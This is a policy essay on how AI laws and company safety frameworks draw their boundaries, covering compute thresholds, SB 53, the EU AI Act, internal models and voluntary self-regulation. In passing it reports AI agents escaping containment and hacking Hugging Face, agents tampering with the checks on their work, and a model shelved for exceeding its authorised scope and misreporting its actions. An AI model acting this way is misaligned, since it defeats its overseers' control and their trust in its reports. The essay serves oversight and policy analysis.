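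Governments responded by creating bodies responsible for system-wide risk. The United States set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the European Union the European Systemic Risk Board, and Britain the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England. New Basel rules required the largest and most connected banks to hold extra capital. They also introduced a capital buffer, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, that national authorities raise in a boom and release in a downturn. Supervisors now test many banks against the same imagined crisis at the same time.

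These bodies have had some success. In March 2020 the Financial Policy Committee cut Britain's buffer from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic. But in September 2022 British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds had to sell those bonds at once, and the Bank of England had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds to stop prices falling. The committee had identified the danger in 2018, but the funds were outside the part of the system it watched most closely.

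### Why the laws count operations

AI laws group risk by model, and sometimes by company, and use training compute as the main threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York use 10^26, a figure that first appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

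Legislators chose compute because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because a company can estimate it before training starts. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a finished or partly finished model, and by then the danger may already exist. The thresholds also spared small firms. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest model of early 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold was just below the frontier of the time and the American threshold was above it.

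SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria. The department must also consider whether the definition still applies to models "at the frontier", and a compute threshold does worse on that criterion each year.

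### How quickly the boundary decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it needs

operations = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

An older estimate was closer to threefold a year, so it is worth seeing how much the rate matters.

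| Time | At sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

At the faster rate, a capability that just reaches California's threshold today would drop below the European one in about 15 months, and at the slower rate in about 25 months. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too narrow over time, because dangerous models fall below it. Growing budgets can also make it too broad, because more companies can afford to train large models that are no longer unusual.

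A training threshold also leaves out what happens after training. A company can often get better results from the same model by letting it work for longer or by running many copies.

Some frontier models have already fallen below the threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. SB 53 counts both reinforcement learning and the first stage of training, and according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes both.

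The forum post called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov was more cautious in a reply, pointing out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that a developer with the latest methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match the first version of Fable 5. If the worst dangers appear only in models of that size, the threshold is still of some use.

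The disclosure still shows that the boundary fails by the law's own standard. SB 53 is supposed to cover models at the frontier, but some models that advanced the frontier do not meet its definition of a "frontier model". California's law therefore shares this weakness, though nobody has shown that any harm resulted.

### Which duties follow the company and which follow the model

SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. Under the statute, a company becomes a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, even one model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" one if it also passes the revenue limit. The company is then covered whatever it releases afterwards, but most of the duties concern only models above the compute threshold.

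| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Which models it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Models above 10^26 |
| Publish a transparency report on release | All frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified model above 10^26 |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Models above 10^26 |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Models above 10^26 |
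| Protect whistle-blowers | All frontier developers | Attaches to the company's treatment of safety staff |

Suppose a large developer trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then releases a better one trained with 8 × 10^25. The company is still a large frontier developer and must keep its framework for the first model. The law does not require it to extend the framework to the second, publish a transparency report about it, or report incidents involving it. Many companies would do some of this anyway because their own frameworks are broader than the law requires. If all of a developer's models stayed below 10^26, the law would not apply to it, and neither would the law's protections for whistle-blowers.

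Later training can take a model over the threshold, because the definition counts the compute used for any material modification as well as for the original run. Another 3 × 10^25 operations would take the second model to 1.1 × 10^26. The definition does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The larger model's compute may therefore not count, although it helped to produce the smaller model's abilities.

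The gap for smaller models was deliberate. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), legislators responded to opposition by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, raising the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

An event can also fall outside the law for reasons other than compute. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which may be enough to explain the state's position. Lowering the compute threshold would not have brought such an incident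 under that part of the definition.

### Ways to repair the boundary

The European Commission can also place a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the EU's top tier, for models posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider the model's abilities, the kinds of data it handles and how many businesses and people use it. If a model is above the threshold, its provider can argue that the model does not belong in the tier. Compute is therefore a starting presumption that officials can correct in both directions, but only if somebody notices the model. They could miss one that used little compute and has few users but is unusually capable in biology.

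The Commission can also change the number itself through secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power to adjust by regulation who counted as a covered developer. Legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature has to pass a new law to act on them.

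Even a prompt revision of the threshold could arrive late. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If legislators accepted the first recommendations and a new threshold took effect in January 2028, it would come two and a quarter years after the signing. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at signing would by then need about 1.8 × 10^24.

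A lower threshold also has drawbacks. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said it was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and could burden smaller developers to the advantage of rich ones. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the first point by showing that some leading models were much closer to the threshold. The concern about smaller developers still stands. Efficient methods spread unevenly, so a threshold low enough to catch the most skilled developer will also catch less skilled ones whose models are harmless.

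An entity-based rule avoids much of this by regulating the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggested triggers such as a company's spending on AI research. Under such a rule, a large developer could not avoid its duties by training a model efficiently. The duties could also cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as security, internal research and the treatment of staff who raise concerns.

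SB 53 already bases coverage on the developer, and it could also apply its duties to all of a large developer's models. But spending and revenue are also proxies. A well-funded laboratory with no product has little or no revenue, so under SB 53 it can train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the heavier duties. A rule based on a developer's size would also miss a small team that builds a dangerous model cheaply from published methods. Ziosi and others treat which companies SB 53-style rules should cover as an open question.

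Another possibility is to measure something closer to ability. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. More efficient training methods lower the loss, so the measure would not weaken over time as a compute threshold does. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

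On 18 November 2026 California's government proposed baseline standards that the state would set and all AI companies would follow, much like Scotland's minimum rules for farmers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and wider incident reporting. The value of these recommendations for models below the threshold will depend on how much the baseline requires of small firms.

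### Providers who decide that a system is not high-risk

Compute thresholds at least leave companies little room to argue about whether they are covered, whereas the EU AI Act lets a provider decide for itself that a system on the Act's high-risk list is not high-risk.

Article 6 of the Act lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk, even for a listed use such as hiring, if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task, preparation for a human assessment, or improving work a person has finished. This exemption never covers systems that profile people. Under the 2024 text, the provider must document its assessment, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

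The exemption makes sense for a tool that only converts CVs into a standard format. It cannot cover one that ranks applicants, because ranking people on their personal qualities is profiling. A tool that writes a three-line summary of each application is harder to classify. Its provider may call this preparatory work, although a recruiter with 400 applications may read only the summaries. The provider is the first to decide whether the exemption applies, and it saves the cost of the high-risk duties if it decides that it does.

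Classification was already difficult before this exemption was finalised. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, sorted 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have a yearly bias audit for software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring, but each employer decides whether its software does. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others probably used no such software, but neither the researchers nor a regulator looking at the same websites could have told those employers from ones that had broken the law or had decided it did not apply.

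The EU's database should make this easier to check because authorities can see who has claimed the exemption. They can also reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems do not begin until December 2027, so Europe is exposed to this weakness but has no record yet of its effects.

### Models that stay inside the company

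Many product rules take effect when a firm sells the product. An AI company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, mainly to write code and run experiments for the next model. Delaying a release because the model seems dangerous extends this internal use.

Kaplan's charts show results that outsiders do not normally see. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology press report, they include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly available Claude model.

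SB 53 does address such models. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training, and a large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it manages risk from internal use. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the public records law. According to National Law Review, the company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model to others. The confidential summaries do not cover internal models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

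The EU AI Act mainly covers models that a provider places on the market. Under its recitals, a model also counts as on the market if the provider builds it into its own product. The exception is a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only speeds up a company's research might fit this exception, but a regulator could argue that research on the next product is essential to that product. For models that a company intends to sell, signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to assess risk during development too.

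Companies have begun to fill part of the gap themselves. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that laboratories publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how they divide their computing power, and it includes internal figures from Anthropic. These measurements track a company's activity, so they would catch a risk spread across several internal models. For now, though, Anthropic decides what to publish and when.

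### Agents that work in teams

A company can test every model, including those below the threshold, and still miss a danger that appears only when models work together. Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, where one agent builds on another's work.

Cheating could spread among AI agents that work together. An agent cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it properly, for instance by tampering with the check on its work. An agent that rarely cheats alone might cheat more often after reading a teammate's work and seeing that cheating earned credit.

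Suppose a company tests its agents one at a time and finds that each cheats on 2% of tasks. If it then gives 200 agents one task each, it will expect about 4 cheats. But if half of them work beside an agent that cheats, and this raises their cheating rate to 30%, the total will be about 32.

These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller, especially if the company monitors its agents well. Cheating on a task is also much less serious than a catastrophe. But the example has the same structure as the banks' problem, because testing each agent alone can give accurate results for each one and still be misleading about the group.

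Frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for each model separately. The EU Code comes closest to covering interactions between models. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems or fail to coordinate with them, and signatories must consider these tendencies when they assess their own models. No published framework appears to require tests of several companies' models in combination, and a single company could hardly run such tests without its competitors' help. Each company also knows little about how its competitors' agents behave. The frameworks are therefore also at risk of missing dangers that arise when models interact, though there is no documented case of this yet.

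Bank supervisors solved the equivalent problem by collecting data from many firms and testing them against the same hypothetical crisis. An AI agency could put agents from several developers into one simulated network, introduce a single cheat and measure how far the cheating spread. It could also check whether many products rely on the same model, so that one flaw would affect them all at once, just as a practice shared by many farms can pollute a whole river. Developers would have to give the agency access to their models, including unreleased ones, and none of the laws described here requires this for a joint test.

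## Safety rules that the firm writes and can change

Each AI company currently writes most of its own detailed safety rules and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Companies would need some common rules to test their models together. Braithwaite foresaw some of the problems that arise when firms control their own rules. His 1982 proposal for enforced self-regulation listed the scheme's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

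A company that writes its own rules can fit them to its own plant, change them faster than a legislature can, and cover hazards that a general law misses. American coal mines already worked partly this way, since each operator wrote a roof-support plan for its own mine and federal officials had to approve it. Braithwaite expected managers to feel more committed to rules they had written themselves. He also expected prosecutors to win more cases, because a rule written for one company leaves less room to argue about what it requires.

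One weakness was the cost to agencies of approving a vast number of separate rulebooks. Companies might also write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law. Officials who negotiated with one company at a time might come to share its views, and nobody could fully guarantee the independence of a company's compliance group. Braithwaite also worried that a law made for a single firm would carry less moral weight than one that binds everybody.

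His main protection against weak rules was to require a public agency to approve them. Leaving out that step saves the government the cost of approval, but it means no outsider can refuse a bad rule or amendment. The best evidence on what happens without such approval comes from schemes that companies could leave or ignore with little consequence.

### Wall Street's voluntary supervisor

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks volunteer for group-wide supervision. The European Union was about to require financial groups operating there to have a supervisor for the whole group, and these banks had none. A bank that volunteered could meet the European requirement and also use its own risk models to calculate the capital of its brokerage arm. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all did so.

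Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a report by the SEC's inspector general, found that the bank met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. Supervisors had noticed that it held many mortgage securities, managed their risks poorly and had about $33 of assets for every $1 of shareholders' money, but they did not make it change course. The SEC had also admitted the bank to the programme before finishing its inspection.

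Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme that September. He called it "fundamentally flawed from the beginning" because banks could opt in or out.

The inspector general's report cannot show that voluntary membership caused the collapse. SEC staff disputed many of its findings, and banks under compulsory supervision also failed in the same crisis. The Government Accountability Office later found that some of the investment banks were more heavily indebted in 1998, before the programme existed. The inspector general's report is better evidence that a firm can follow every rule and still be unsafe, and that a supervisor who depends on a firm's consent may not press that firm hard.

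### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Members had to sign up, but for years they judged their own progress, and the association did not publicly punish those that fell behind.

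Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the public register of toxic releases to follow about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and industry. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such a scheme is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, since a firm can share in the programme's good name without paying for cleaner plants.

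Simply comparing members with non-members is risky because dirtier firms joined, and they might have improved slowly anyway. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joins. They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing three to four years of progress.

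In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists found the opposite for accidents, estimating that membership cut a plant's likelihood of having one by about 69%. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. Braithwaite had expected voluntary programmes to work best against violations that cost the company money.

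Both pollution studies cover the years before the association required members to get outside certification, so they don't show that Responsible Care still fails. Their results are also a reason not to judge a safety programme by a single kind of harm.

### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked when such promises change conduct. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under a federal policy, a company that looked for its own violations and reported them could receive a lower penalty. Short and Toffel treated these reports as a commitment to self-regulate and examined whether the facilities complied better afterwards.

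Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a firm's willingness to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

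AI companies only partly fit this description when they wrote their first frameworks. They acted before any law required them to, which is a favourable sign. But no public inspector was monitoring them, and the embedded assessors who arrived in 2026 came by invitation.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the longest public record of changes. The first version, in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund recall that Anthropic used to describe the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

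A footnote made Anthropic's promise conditional. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that in that case it would press the US government to act.

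Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the revisions.

| Version | Notable changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Removes fixed tests. A model's ability to copy itself and act autonomously prompts more testing instead of stricter safeguards | Mostly looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. Drops a promise to define tests for the next level in advance | Mixed |
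| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or those working for a state | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Removes the implied pause. Adds risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic's freedom to pause | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, demand an external review and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
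| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the automated-research threshold. Requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions but lets fewer staff read the full report | Mixed |

In a small revision on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it would have to meet when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May. Anthropic reasoned that the threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a trick that defeats the filters is more likely to cause than a theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but no outsider had to accept it before the change took effect.

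Version 3.4 shows how much can depend on how a threshold is defined. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while other factors, such as a shortage of chips, halve it. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress would continue at the old rate. The company explains that the threshold is meant to detect progress that will keep accelerating. The definition fits that purpose, but it leaves out cases where AI already does much of the work and progress would speed up as soon as the shortage ended.

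### What version 3.0 gave up

The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's plans for itself, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company's own plans include keeping its ASL-3 protections. The rewrite moved security strong enough to stop theft by state-backed attackers to the recommendations. The old version had presented some of these recommendations as the company's own obligations.

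Version 3.0 also changed the list of dangers. Williams and Freund record that it removed radiological and nuclear risks, as well as references to cyber operations, which the firm had been assessing without making them a formal category. It added sabotage by AI systems and separated novel chemical and biological weapons from known ones. It did not explain the removals. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which makes the removal of cyber operations look awkward.

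In exchange, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, covering public models and certain internal ones. Each report must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then lists limitations and includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The format gives critics definite claims to dispute, unlike a bare finding that a model is below a threshold.

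Anthropic's framework requires an external review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise it requires one only if a report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions prevent an outside reader from assessing its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide whether the redactions do so. In practice, Anthropic has gone further by inviting METR to review reports. It also promises a roughly annual outside check of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe.

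Anthropic defended the rewrite partly by pointing out that the old version had pushed staff to build filters against biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the company argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels of protection so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

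Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more favourable after studying it. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will copy the retreat but not the risk reports. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather Anthropic admit the limit than make a promise that nobody expects it to keep. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

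Their conclusion is persuasive about honesty but has less bearing on safety. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that the commitments were binding, although Anthropic had always been able to revise them. That impression may have made people outside the company worry less about its models.

Some of the replacement goals have worked. One was to build an internal method that matched or beat all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around the biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. The company judged the result itself, but a dated, specific goal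 is easier to check than a promise to keep risk acceptable.

The record meets the test for an inherited weakness because Anthropic writes its own rules, has a commercial reason to avoid costly ones, and removed the most costly one before it had to comply. This does not prove that the change caused harm, or that Anthropic would have followed the old rule if it had kept it.

### Rules that depend on rivals

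Other companies make some promises conditional on what their competitors do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

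The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company's reason is that these safeguards do much less good if only one company adopts them. Its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

These clauses respond to a real problem. If a dangerous model is already available without filters, another company's filters protect fewer people and still annoy its customers. But OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's offers limited assurance when the rival has none, because almost any safeguard would meet it.

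The starting point of a conditional rule matters as much as the condition. Suppose two companies each promise to keep strict safeguards unless the other abandons them. Both start with strict safeguards and have no reason under their rules to change. Now suppose each instead promises to adopt strict safeguards once the other has. Both start with weak safeguards and wait. The companies are equally willing to match each other in both cases, but they have strict safeguards only in the first.

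Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic moved in this direction when it replaced a framework that started from strong future safeguards it could lower with one that starts from weaker safeguards it may raise. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match them, delaying development if necessary. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build such a model, it will require a strong safety argument and delay if necessary to produce one. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at comparable cost, Anthropic promises only "a significant effort" to match it and will not necessarily delay.

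Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A regulator that received every company's safety evidence could supply some of that information. It could also tell all the companies to adopt a safeguard on the same day, so that none would have to adopt it before the others.

### Low marks for every company

The research organisation SaferAI has made the most detailed graded comparison of these documents. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

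Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, stated the capability level at which it would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

The scores depend on the choice of criteria. Requiring numerical risk limits, for instance, penalises companies that think nobody can estimate such numbers honestly. The scores also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which would probably have lost marks for removing the implied pause and gained some for risk reports. Still, a disagreement about style does not easily explain the 52% figure, because nearly half of what SaferAI considered good practice had not been written down by anyone in the industry.

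### When the promise becomes law

Before 2026, a company that broke its framework risked embarrassment and perhaps some staff resignations. SB 53 changed this by requiring large developers in California to follow the frameworks they publish. Ziosi and others call this approach "trust but verify", because companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can check their claims. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

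Making a company's written rules legally binding adds the force that Responsible Care lacked, but it also gives the company a reason to keep them vague. If two companies take the same precautions and only one writes them down in detail, that company alone can break the law by skipping one. Company lawyers will therefore prefer words such as "appropriate" and "as needed". The agency Braithwaite proposed could have rejected such wording, but California has no equivalent power.

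The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is small for the companies subject to the law's main duties. Even a developer with the minimum annual revenue for those duties, $500 million, takes in about $1.37 million a day. Several violations could cost more, however, and a public finding would damage the company's reputation.

Another gap is that a large developer has 30 days to publish a change to its framework. On a plain reading of the statute, a company could relax a rule on Monday, release a model under the new rule on Tuesday and tell the public the following month. Anthropic avoids this by promising to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, but this is a voluntary commitment.

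#### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as reaching the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misaligned model at that level, that the company had not put them in place, and that it had therefore broken SB 53.

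OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could pursue a goal independently over a long period. It had judged, partly from indirect evidence, that the model lacked this autonomy. Fortune reported that OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous, intended to clarify it, and was confident that it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had campaigned for SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

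Braithwaite thought that rules written for one company would make violations easier to prove. In this case, OpenAI wrote the rule and also gave the official interpretation of it, after the release. Even if OpenAI had always intended that reading, a regulator who had approved the text beforehand could have asked what it meant. Without SB 53, however, only OpenAI's reputation would have been at stake in the dispute.

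The California Attorney General, who alone can seek penalties under SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty under the law appears to have become public since then. The Attorney General may have found no violation, may still be investigating, or may have other priorities.

#### Two documents for one company

Companies can also keep their best-known safety policy separate from the document they write to comply with the law. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while SB 53 defines the term using specific numbers of casualties and dollars in damage.

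The legal document has to use the statute's definitions and cover every topic the statute lists. Keeping the voluntary document separate makes sense because it can then set ambitious goals that lawyers would otherwise soften or delete. If every missed goal could lead to a penalty, Anthropic might never have published a target date for its filter-testing project.

But the separation also means that readers cannot assume California can enforce a reassuring promise. When Anthropic removed the implied pause in February, it changed its voluntary policy, which did not by itself change the requirements in its compliance document. The ban on misleading statements limits a developer's freedom over its voluntary policy, because it covers what the developer tells the public about managing catastrophic risk wherever the statement appears, but it would not stop the developer from openly changing that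 policy.

### A shelved model and a delayed training run

OpenAI's decision to hold back a model that could have earned money suggests that self-written rules have some value. In September 2026 the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. These tested whether the model stayed within the authorised scope of a task and reported the actions it took, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

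*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for a decision that seemed to be its own, but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

Two months later Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who explained that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

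Both companies gave up something. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The wait was easier for Anthropic than it would have been for most companies, because its stock-market debut eleven days before the announcement had raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

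The delay may affect safety much less than its length suggests, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. He expected a larger effect from another of Anthropic's steps, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If the company continued this practice throughout a period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later than it otherwise would.

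Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a firm that pauses is making a sacrifice or just has a convenient gap in its schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the pause on later stages of their training. Another replied that, after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

#### Rules or judgement?

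OpenAI's published thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. They set no general standard for honesty or for staying within instructions, the qualities GPT-6.1 Astra lacked. A written rule may still have played a part, because the framework requires safeguards against misaligned models with strong cyber abilities, and the earlier Astra model had already reached the Critical level. But OpenAI's reported explanation was based on test results and an unspecified "bar", which suggests managers applied an internal standard beyond the published thresholds.

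Paying customers would also notice these faults. A coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. As with chemical accidents, the company's interest coincided with the public's. The decision is therefore encouraging evidence of how OpenAI treats dangers that also hurt it, but little evidence of how it would treat a profitable model that endangered only third parties.

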